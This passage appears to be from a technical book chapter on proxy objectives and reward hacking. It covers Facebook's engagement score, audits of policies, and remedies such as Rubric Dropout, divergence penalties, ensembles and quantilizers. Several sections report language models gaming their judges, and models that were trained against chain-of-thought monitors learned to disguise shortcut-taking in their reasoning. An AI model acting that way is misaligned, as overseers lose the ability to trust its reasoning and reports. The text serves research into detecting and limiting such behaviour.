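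In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles about animals and self-care struggled. One BuzzFeed post that mocked white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to produce bad content or fall behind.

Facebook's own researchers heard much the same from politicians. According to an internal report of April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties told the company that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online (Stars and Stripes, 2021, reprinting a Washington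 Post story on the same report). Company data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshared posts was amplifying angry voices, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

This evidence has limits. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in blaming the algorithm, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, so the rise can't all be attributed to the ranking. Some things also improved, as time on the platform fell, which Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. The complaints about the ranking came from several countries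 and from people who stood to gain by exploiting the score, and they were consistent with what the weights rewarded.

Facebook replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, added that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

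That team proposed removing a part of the score called downstream MSI, which promoted posts that long chains of users were likely to share and comment on. Early tests showed that this reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for political and health posts in spring 2020. An internal Facebook plan would have extended the removal to all posts in high-risk countries, partly because the software that identified political posts missed many of them there. When the team proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI, according to a memo by the team's leader. By then Facebook was using the score to judge changes to the score, so a change that worked by removing inflated interactions was likely to be rejected.

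Facebook moved away from the score for politics in August 2021, when it expanded tests that gave less weight to the likelihood of comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the drawbacks of relying on engagement for such topics now outweighed the benefits. News in general lost visibility over the following years, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). The company has since partly reversed its policy on political posts, and Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content* (2025) announces that it will treat them more like other posts again.

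### A learned policy that people responded to well

People's responses can also make a policy work better. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to manage a shared resource and tested it on thousands of human players.

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units and holds at most that many. In each round, the policy gives players units from the pool. They keep as many as they like, as real money, and return the rest, which grows by 40 per cent. If everyone returns about 71 per cent of what they receive, the pool stays the same size. Each player earns more in the short run by returning nothing, but if the pool empties, the game ends.

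Simple policies failed in opposite ways. Equal shares allowed players to keep their units and rely on others to refill the pool, and the pool usually collapsed. When shares were proportional to what each player had returned in the last round, a player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in any later round. Sixty per cent of those games lasted all 40 rounds, but none still had all four players taking part at the end.

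Koster and colleagues recorded several hundred games under many different policies and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then used reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximised these virtual players' total earnings. With new human players, the learned policy produced a surplus about 150 per cent larger than the proportional rule's, and a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. About 36 per cent of its games ended with all four players active, though the figure for an even blend of the two simple rules was 30 per cent.

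The objective was a plain sum with no term for equality. Maximising a sum can favour giving everything to one person, but here the total depended on keeping people willing and able to contribute, so sharing increased it. The policy cut off players who returned nothing, usually for only one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally as the pool filled.

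Koster and colleagues used this behaviour to build a rule that they could explain to players. With $R$ units in the pool, a fraction $w = (R/200)^{22}$ is shared equally and the rest is shared in proportion to what players last returned. At 200 units everything is shared equally, at 190 about a third is, and at 150 almost nothing is. In a new experiment, players earned about as much under the rule as under the learned policy, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then retrained the policy on data from 453 more groups. Players earned more under the retrained policy than under the rule, but less equally, and they clearly preferred the rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. Part of that preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the rule worked but described only the learned policy's goal.

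In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained policy and fell under the proportional rule. Players cooperated more as they became familiar with the learned policy, whereas Facebook's publishers used their growing knowledge of the score to exploit it.

One reason for the difference is that Koster and colleagues had data on how people behave under many policies and checked their predictions on new players. Another is that their objective left little to exploit, because the money players took home was nearly all that was at stake. The setting was also easier for the policy, because the players came only from the United Kingdom and the United States and could not talk to each other, organise or leave for another game. Rawat relays a warning that models built by imitating people are not robust against opponents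 who know they are being modelled. Publishers and political parties study ranking scores as part of their work, while most of Koster and colleagues' players encountered the policy once, in a session of about half an hour.

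## Testing a policy before it is used

Koster and colleagues could test their policy on thousands of players before anyone depended on it. Designers of tax schedules or transplant rules can rarely do this, so they have to rely on simulations, test cases and the training run. An auditor would sensibly start with a check that needs only a list of outcomes.

### Gains and losses behind the average

Suppose a new policy raises the average welfare of 100 people from 70 to 74, while five of them fall from 40 to 0. Those five lose 200 points in total, but the other 95 gain 600, or about 6.3 each, so the average still rises. An auditor who sorts the outcomes from lowest to highest will immediately see that five people are now at 0, when nobody was below 40 before.

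A single measure of inequality can easily miss this. If the other 95 people all have the same welfare, the Gini coefficient rises only from 0.02 to 0.05. Equality times productivity, one of the AI Economist's objectives, goes up from 6,848 to 7,026.

Averages for each group may not show these losses either. Suppose the 100 people live in five districts of 20. If all five people who lose live in the same district, its average falls by about 5 points. If one lives in each district, every district's average rises by exactly 4. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) points out that a subgroup average is still an average and doesn't identify the people who ended up worse off.

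In a simulator, the auditor can run the old and new policies on the same simulated people, with the same chance events, and count how many do worse under the new one. In a real trial, each person gets only one of the policies, so nobody can observe how they would have done under the other. *What's the Harm?* (2022) explains that even experimental data therefore can't identify the fraction of people harmed, though they can put bounds on it.

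For example, suppose 70 per cent of patients recover under the old policy and 74 per cent under the new one. The fraction harmed by the new policy could be anything from 0 to 26 per cent, because any number of the 26 per cent who did not recover under it might have recovered under the old one. Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. If recovery rose from 50 to 98 per cent in the younger half and fell from 90 to 50 per cent in the older half, the fraction harmed must be between 20 and 26 per cent.

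Detecting rare harms requires a large sample. An auditor who finds no serious harm among 300 randomly chosen people can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent, which in a city of a million could still mean thousands of people. The audit will also miss losses among housebound people if nobody records their health or home visits. Finding that some people lose out doesn't prove that a policy is wrong, since any change to the rules for allocating livers, for example, will deprive somebody of a transplant.

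### Small changes to the weights

Suppose a city can spend 100 units of money on vaccination, which adds 1.00 point to the score per unit, or on screening, which adds 1.05. A policy that maximises the total score spends everything on screening. If the city raises the weight on vaccination by 6 per cent, vaccination adds 1.06 points per unit, and the maximising policy spends everything on vaccination instead. The best possible score rises only from 105 to 106, so an auditor has to compare the allocations as well as the scores.

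A jump like this shows that the allocation is at a corner. If each service's points grew with the square root of its funding, returns would diminish, and the same change in weight would raise vaccination's share of the budget only from 47.6 to 50.5 per cent.

The changes should be about as large as the designers' uncertainty. If nobody on the team can explain why a weight is 0.50 rather than 0.53, and that difference determines which service closes, the team has not deliberately chosen which one to close.

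Some corner solutions stay the same when the weights change slightly. If screening added 2.00 points per unit, the city would have to double the weight on vaccination before any money moved. The auditor should therefore also look for people or services that get nothing. A jump in the allocation can be harmless if the money only moves between two suppliers of the same vaccine.

With a learned policy, changing the weights means training again, and two runs with identical weights can differ by chance, so the auditor needs several runs at the original weights to know how much variation is normal. A policy that stays the same may also be insensitive to the weights, like the language model whose overlong answers hardly changed until its designers cut the weight on length to a quarter. In a small enough problem, the auditor can calculate the best allocation directly, without a trained policy. The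 test that edits answers before training doesn't require one either.

### A second judge during training

A test at the end of training can miss that an earlier version was better. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a way to catch the decline as it happens in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained small Qwen3 language models on medical checklists of about 30 items each, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge that supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, they tested the current model on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts, none of them used in training, with criteria written by physicians.

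Two models judged each test answer. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from a different developer, costs 20 times as much and would have been too expensive to use for every training answer. Yang and colleagues tracked both scores, the gap between them, and the overclaim rate, which is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects.

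For the model with 8 billion parameters, the training judge's and stronger judge's scores rose together at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. In a parallel experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 per cent to about 46 per cent by step 600.

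The size of the gap means little, because one judge may be more lenient. A constant bias, such as 20 extra points on every answer, would create a gap but couldn't make one score fall while the other rises. A bias that depends on the style of the answers could, for instance if the stronger judge scored lists lower and training produced more of them. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit, so the decline is unlikely to come only from the stronger judge's bias.

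A designer with these results would probably keep the version from step 240. But 600 steps allow 30 tests, and the highest of 30 noisy scores is likely to be slightly higher than that version's true performance. The chosen version needs one more test, on cases that were not used to choose it.

Data from the training run cannot fully replace an outside measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for models that learn from an automatic checker's verdicts. The checker could accept exactly the same answers in two situations, one where all of them are correct and one where some are wrong. Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, so it produces the same record of prompts, answers, rewards and updates in both. A monitor that uses only this record must raise the alarm in both situations or in neither. The proof rules out guaranteed detection, but a monitor may still do well in practice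 if its designers know what exploitation usually looks like.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy called Rubric Dropout, which removes a random selection of checklist items from the reward at each training step. All the answers to a prompt lose the same items, because comparing answers marked on different criteria would be meaningless. This is meant to stop the model from relying on a trick that satisfies one item, since that item often won't count.

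To see why this might work, let $w_k$ be the weight of item $k$, and $\delta_k$ the difference between an answer's mark on that item and the average mark in its group. If training drops each item independently with probability $f$, the answer's lead over its group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k \delta_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

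Suppose two answers each lead by 10 points, one because of a single item worth 10 and the other because of ten items worth 1 each. When $f$ is a half, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 for the single-item lead and about 1.6 for the ten-item lead. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from gains across many items than from a gain on one. Yang and colleagues treat this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

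The stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

| Items dropped | Medical, best score | Medical, average over steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the items dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peak scores with and without dropout differ much less than the later scores, so a designer who has a second judge and stops at the peak gains little from dropout. It is more useful to someone who has to keep training without knowing where the peak is.

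Nearly all these results come from single runs. Yang and colleagues repeated one medical run, which used a model with 4 billion parameters and dropped half the items. The model scored 26.2 per cent in one run and 23.1 per cent in the other, compared with 23.2 per cent without dropout. The 3-point gain in the first run was the largest medical gain in the study, but the second run did not reproduce it. The larger model's 7-point gain in science is more convincing because it is more than twice the difference between the two medical runs.

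The strength and form of the dropout also matter. In the larger medical model, dropping 60 per cent of the items did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining items didn't cover everything that makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the items on which answers differed most did worse still. Near-duplicate items weaken the method, since a trick still raises the score if one copy remains. Dropping similar items together appeared to add between 0.8 and 2.8 points, but the 2.8 comes from one pair of the repeated runs, and the other pair shows a loss of 1.1.

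Rubric Dropout would be hard to apply to a short welfare index. The method always keeps at least three items, so it couldn't drop any from an index of health, income and equality. It can also drop a critical item as easily as a trivial one. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting items that must always count, but they didn't test this.

### Comparing behaviour with a trusted policy

When an outside measure is unavailable or arrives too late, an auditor can compare a policy's behaviour with that of a policy people already trust. Pan and colleagues tried this in traffic and epidemic simulations. They chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results as the trusted policy. They then ran each unknown policy and checked at regular intervals what the trusted policy would have done in the same situation.

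If the trusted policy takes action $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the unknown policy takes it with probability $q_i$, one of their measures, the Hellinger distance, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2$$

The distance between two policies is 0 when they choose each action with the same probability and 1 when they never choose the same action. Suppose that on one day of the epidemic the trusted policy would tighten restrictions with probability 0.1, keep them with probability 0.8 and loosen them with probability 0.1. If an unknown policy's probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its distance from the trusted policy is about 0.33. Pan and colleagues' detectors summarise these distances over a whole run by their average or their range (largest minus smallest). Another detector averages a similar measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

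One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, leaving out ambiguous cases. The table gives the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guessed at random would score 50 per cent.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
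|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, too small an area | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. On the epidemic task, scores ranged from 45.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, to 88.1 per cent. That task had only six problematic and seven acceptable policies, or 42 pairs, so each correctly ranked pair adds 2.4 percentage points. Small differences on this task therefore mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest scores, 19 and 37 correct pairs, is harder to dismiss.

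A likely reason for that gap is that some policies differ from the trusted one only briefly. Suppose one policy is at a distance of 0.9 on 10 days out of 200 and 0 on the rest. Another is at a harmless 0.05 every day. Their averages are 0.045 and 0.05, so the harmless policy looks more suspicious on average, but their ranges are 0.9 and 0. A policy that behaves badly in the same way every day, however, would have a high average and a range of zero. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect can't tell which detector to use, and relying on whichever gives the highest reading will produce more false alarms.

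A policy can also differ from a trusted one without being harmful. The large networks that imposed epidemic restrictions early behaved unusually, but many governments would have welcomed their results. Conversely, a policy that does something absurd once in 100,000 decisions would almost certainly look normal in the 5 to 32 runs that Pan and colleagues used for each policy.

To detect reward hacking in language models, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) counts unusual answers instead of comparing probabilities. It measures how far each answer lies, in the reward model's internal representation, from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. An answer counts as unusual if fewer than 1 per cent of the original answers would be expected to lie as far out. The share of unusual answers rose as reward hacking emerged. But this method could miss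 a flaw that the reward model doesn't represent at all.

Such general measures are meant to overcome the weakness of narrower ones. Wang and colleagues call it unsustainable to watch for one symptom at a time, such as long answers or heavy formatting, because a policy can learn to avoid whichever one the designers are watching for.

### When a check becomes part of the reward

Pan and colleagues raise the possibility of adding a working detector to the objective, so that training removes the bad behaviour automatically, but warn that the policy would then optimise against the detector. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a model trained with a monitor's score in its reward cheated less on programming tasks for about 400 steps, then learned to disguise its reasoning and went back to cheating.

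Google reported a similar case in October 2026. Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts. Google analysed a small earlier training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on this reasoning. The figures for this analysis are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

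Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61 per cent, but features of its solutions that go along with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. Anyone using only the reasoning as a check would have seen the first change and taken it for a great improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

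This was a single run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google's policy, which is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. Google does use the monitors' findings to repair flawed training environments.

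Rejecting a policy that fails a check and training another also favours policies that can pass, but the effect is weaker and easier to calculate. Suppose half of all trained policies are flawed, and a check catches nine in ten of the flawed ones and passes every sound one. Then 1 in 11 of the policies that pass is flawed. If 99 per cent of trained policies are flawed, about 10 in 11 of those that pass are flawed, so a designer who has rejected dozens of policies should be wary of the first one that passes. This calculation fails once the check is part of the reward, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the check misses, and the check may then catch fewer than nine in ten flawed policies.

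## Limiting the optimisation and revising the objective

A check can only reject a policy after training has produced it. Designers can also limit the optimisation itself, by restricting how far training pushes each component of the objective or how far the policy moves from a trusted one. If they can monitor the results closely enough, they can instead let the optimisation run and keep revising the objective.

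### Floors and ceilings on components

The simplest limit is a minimum for something that maximising the formula would otherwise sacrifice. The city that maximised total years of healthy life gave its whole budget of 10 million to the north, where each million buys 20 years, against 19 in the south. Suppose it now requires at least 60 years in the south. That takes about 3.16 million, the rest buys about 137 years in the north, and the total falls from 200 to about 197. Each year guaranteed to the south lowers the total by about 0.05 of a year. This rate is called a Lagrange multiplier. It is worth publishing because residents who disagree about the figure of 60 can see how a different minimum would change the total.

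A floor does not help when training pushes a component too high. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the level at which each component stops tracking quality, then held the component at that level. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward was based on how closely the wording matched what the person had actually said, and the other depended on whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. To judge quality, they averaged six other automatic measures of wording and variety.

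Training on either of the two rewards alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. The reward's value at the peak is called its proxy point. When a surface was fitted to quality as a function of both rewards, its highest point did not match the two separate proxy points. A designer who measures each component's limit alone and then combines the components is therefore likely to set the limits in the wrong places. In this experiment, limits taken from the joint surface worked better than limits measured separately.

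Let $v_i(\pi)$ be the policy's average score on reward $i$, $\theta_i$ that reward's proxy point, and $D(\pi)$ the policy's divergence from the original model. Their most successful method looks for

$$\min_\pi \; D(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_i(\pi) = \theta_i \text{ for every } i$$

so it changes the model as little as possible while bringing each reward to its target. Training does this by maximising

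$$-D(\pi) + \sum_i \xi_i \bigl(v_i(\pi) - \theta_i\bigr)$$

while adjusting the multipliers $\xi_i$, which act as weights. The target for intent was 0.48. While the score is at 0.40, the weight on intent keeps rising. If the score climbs to 0.52, the weight falls and can turn negative, and training then pushes the score back down. Nobody has to choose fixed weights in advance, and different components can stop at different times, which is impossible if the designer simply ends training early.

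This method finished with the highest quality, though moving its targets 10 per cent up or down lowered quality. A version that treated the targets as minimums came close, but its intent reward exceeded its proxy point. The obvious version, which maximises the usual weighted sum of rewards and caps each one, did worse than both, probably because its weights swung back and forth during training.

Moskovitz and colleagues needed ten training runs to find the targets, although they also allowed ten runs to find good weights for the ordinary sum. Another variant searched for the targets within a single, longer run. Every version needs an outside measure of quality. The one they used is a weak stand-in for human judgement, chosen because over-optimising either reward lowered it, not because it matched what people like. The experiment shows that training can hold two components near a known peak.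 Finding the peak for a welfare index with ten components, some of which take years to respond, would be much harder.

### Staying near a trusted policy

Another approach does not require a target for each component. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that designers pick a proxy that works for the kind of behaviour they have in mind. For example, average speed looks like a sensible measure of traffic flow because, with ordinary drivers, faster traffic means shorter journeys.

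They turn this into a definition. A reward is an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the situations a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This definition is more forgiving than that of Skalse and colleagues, which almost no useful proxy satisfies. The proxy can be very wrong in situations the reference policy never encounters, and a mediocre result counts as reward hacking only if it is worse than the reference policy's.

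The definition leads to a guarantee. Let $\mu_\pi(x)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on each combination $x$ of situation and action, with later times counting for less. The chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\mu_\pi(x)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(x)} - 1$$

Let $g$ be the policy's gain in the proxy over the reference policy, and $G$ its gain in the true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. If the policy never does anything that the reference policy never does, then

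$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

This is because the standardised proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A policy can raise the remainder's average only by spending time differently from the reference policy, and by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of the remainder's standard deviations. Any gain in the proxy above $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ must therefore come from the true reward.

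Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the policy has raised the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward might have fallen despite the same rise in the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is smaller when $r$ is higher.

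### Why the penalty looks at situations

Developers of language models usually penalise differences between the actions that the learned policy and a reference policy would choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also penalise differences in the situations the two policies reach. In their version of the simulated patient with diabetes, the proxy is the cost of treatment and the true reward is health, whereas Pan and colleagues had these the other way round. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step saves money and barely differs from it in any single decision, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

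A crude calculation shows how small differences add up. Suppose glucose moves one notch up or down every five minutes, and the reference policy makes the two equally likely. A policy that makes a rise 55 per cent likely differs very little from the reference at any single step. But after 400 steps, about a day and a half, it leaves glucose 40 notches higher on average, which is two standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. A chatbot answering a single message is an exception. Its answer doesn't lead to a further situation, so a penalty on actions is the same as one that also covers the situations the policy reaches.

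They also prefer chi-squared to the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence because it penalises rare behaviour much more heavily. The policy that Kwa and colleagues described gains 10 points from rare, absurd outcomes that score a million. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence is only 0.0003, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. The penalty is the square root of this, about 10,000, multiplied by the factor that depends on $r$.

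The table gives the true reward in five simulated tasks, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs at the best penalty strength. In the tomato task, a robot waters plants but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
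| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not tested |

Without a penalty, training ended below the reference policy in every task. The penalty on situations prevented this and recovered about 85 per cent of the possible gain in traffic and insulin. In the epidemic it recovered only about 21 per cent. (In the tomato task it beat training on the true reward, which just shows that training is imperfect.)

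These figures are favourable because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty. A designer who could measure the true reward would train on it, so a designer who needs the penalty has to guess its strength. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on situations worked across a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, which makes a bad guess less likely with penalties on situations.

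### Preparing for the worst error

In April 2026 an extension of this method appeared. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the same notation, the worst case is

$$G \;\ge\; r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

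This bound is tighter than the earlier one, but for a policy that raises the proxy, both are positive exactly when $g$ is greater than $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. So the new bound never certifies an improvement that the old one doesn't. It changes which policy training selects when no improvement can be certified.

In the traffic experiment, the earlier method's policy could lose 19,600 standard deviations under the least favourable true reward, compared with 268 for the new method's policy. In the epidemic experiment, the figures were 5.3 million and 63. Part of the improvement comes from better training of the classifier that recognises situations the reference policy rarely meets. The earlier implementation had barely trained it.

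The reference policy scores 0 in this worst case because scores are measured relative to it. Every policy that the general method produced scored below 0, so none was guaranteed to outperform the reference. They could do so only if the true reward was more favourable than the worst case.

On the true reward actually used, the results were mixed:

| Task | Reference policy | Earlier method | Worst-case method |
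|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Epidemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The worst-case method protects against bad outcomes but can reduce performance, as it did in three of the five tasks. It also depends on an assumed value of $r$, because the true value is unknown. In traffic, the method scored −733 when Liu and colleagues set $r$ to 0.4, but −1,034, slightly worse than the reference policy, when they set it to 0.5.

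A second version, closer to the problem of a welfare index, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known components with unknown weights, so the worst case is taken only over the weights. When the components were those in the proxy, the worst-case gain in the epidemic was 0.65 standard deviations. It fell to −0.17 when Liu and colleagues added political cost, which the proxy leaves out. In traffic, it fell from 0.20 to −0.12 when journey time replaced speed as a component. A designer who is sure of the components but unsure of their weights can get a useful guarantee this way, but a single missing component can cancel it, which is consistent with the theorem on omitted attributes.

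The calculation also gives the weights under which the policy performs worst. In traffic, the gap between cars had the highest weight for nearly every policy, so a designer should measure that component more carefully.

### Several scores and several welfare rules

A designer can train several versions of a score and distrust options that get different scores from them, instead of reasoning about every possible error. Amodei and colleagues suggested something like this in 2016, and Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested it on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points. One method used the lowest of the five scores, and another used their average minus a multiple of their variance.

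Suppose three models score one answer 8, 8 and 2, and another answer 5, 5 and 5. The first answer has the higher average, 6 to 5, but the second has the higher minimum, 5 to 2. The second also ranks higher on the average minus half the variance, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 8, which reduces its result to 2. Under either the minimum or the variance penalty, an answer that exploits a flaw in one model gains little unless the other models also overrate it.

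As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a much larger reward model stood in for human preferences. Coste and colleagues also mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement between people. When they generated up to 12,500 answers and picked the best, neither cautious method over-optimised. Final performance was about 75 per cent higher than with a single reward model when labels were corrupted, and about 30 per cent higher when they were not. The plain average still over-optimised with the corrupted labels.

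With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation, but removing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. An ensemble therefore seems most useful because it allows a weaker penalty.

An ensemble's weakness is that reward models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If no comparison in the data involved a housebound patient, five reward models will all give home visits no weight, and their scores will match. In Liu and colleagues' chatbot task, an ensemble raised the true reward only from 15.97 to 16.12, a smaller gain than either penalty method achieved.

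Disagreement about the welfare rule is not a problem of error, so it calls for a different kind of variety. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) train a small set of policies and let people choose among them. They consider the whole $p$-mean family of welfare rules, from maximin through Nash welfare to the sum. A set of policies is an $\alpha$-approximate portfolio if, for every rule in the family, some policy in the set achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible score under that rule.

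The harsher example with Ana and Ben shows how few policies this can take. Ana gains 0.01 from each of the 100 units and Ben gains 1.0. The even split gives each of them half of the most they could get, so no rule in the family can rate any allocation more than twice as highly, and this one policy is already a portfolio with $\alpha = 0.5$. Adding the allocations that maximise the sum and maximin raises $\alpha$ only to about 0.6, because rules between maximin and Nash welfare give their highest scores to compromises that are not among these three policies.

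The number of policies needed grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.9 makes this about five times as large. For a health programme that can contact only some of its beneficiaries, Kim and colleagues produced three policies with $\alpha = 0.6$ and showed how each affected people of different ages and levels of education. Staff can discuss that more easily than the value of $p$. The cost is repeated training, since the method has to find the best policy for many values of $p$. A portfolio also offers no protection against a bad measure, because every policy in it relies on the same ones.

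### Stopping short of the maximum

The methods above still look for the best policy under some modified score. A quantilizer, which Taylor proposed in 2016, instead takes the options that the reference policy might choose, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how likely the reference policy was to choose each one.

If $q$ is a tenth, no option becomes more than ten times as likely as under the reference policy. The expected amount of any harm, including harms nobody anticipated, can therefore be at most ten times as large. The same bound holds for picking the best of ten samples. The chi-squared divergence of a quantilizer is exactly $1/q - 1$, or 9 when $q$ is a tenth, so the guarantee for correlated proxies also applies to quantilizers.

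The earlier example with a heavy-tailed error shows what this can gain:

| Pick at random from the top | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 31% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1.28 |
| 1% | 0.77 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |

When the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, a maximiser with unlimited options would end up with true welfare near 0. With a light-tailed error, true welfare would not peak and then fall as the options increased, so a quantilizer would give up real gains for no benefit. A designer who doesn't know which kind of error the proxy has must weigh the risk of over-optimising against the risk of losing those gains.

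Quantilizers have two practical drawbacks. The bound multiplies when a policy applies the method separately to each decision. With ten decisions and $q$ at a tenth, a particular sequence could become ten billion times as likely as under the reference policy, so the method has to rank whole plans, which are harder to generate and score. The method also offers little when the reference policy is poor. For example, it cannot propose a bus lane if none of the plans a transport department would consider includes one.

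Designers can instead make the reward level off. If reported income stops counting above a certain amount, an enormous reporting error raises the reward no more than a modest one. This limits the effect of errors in reported income, the component whose errors have the heaviest tail, but it also removes credit for real gains above that amount.

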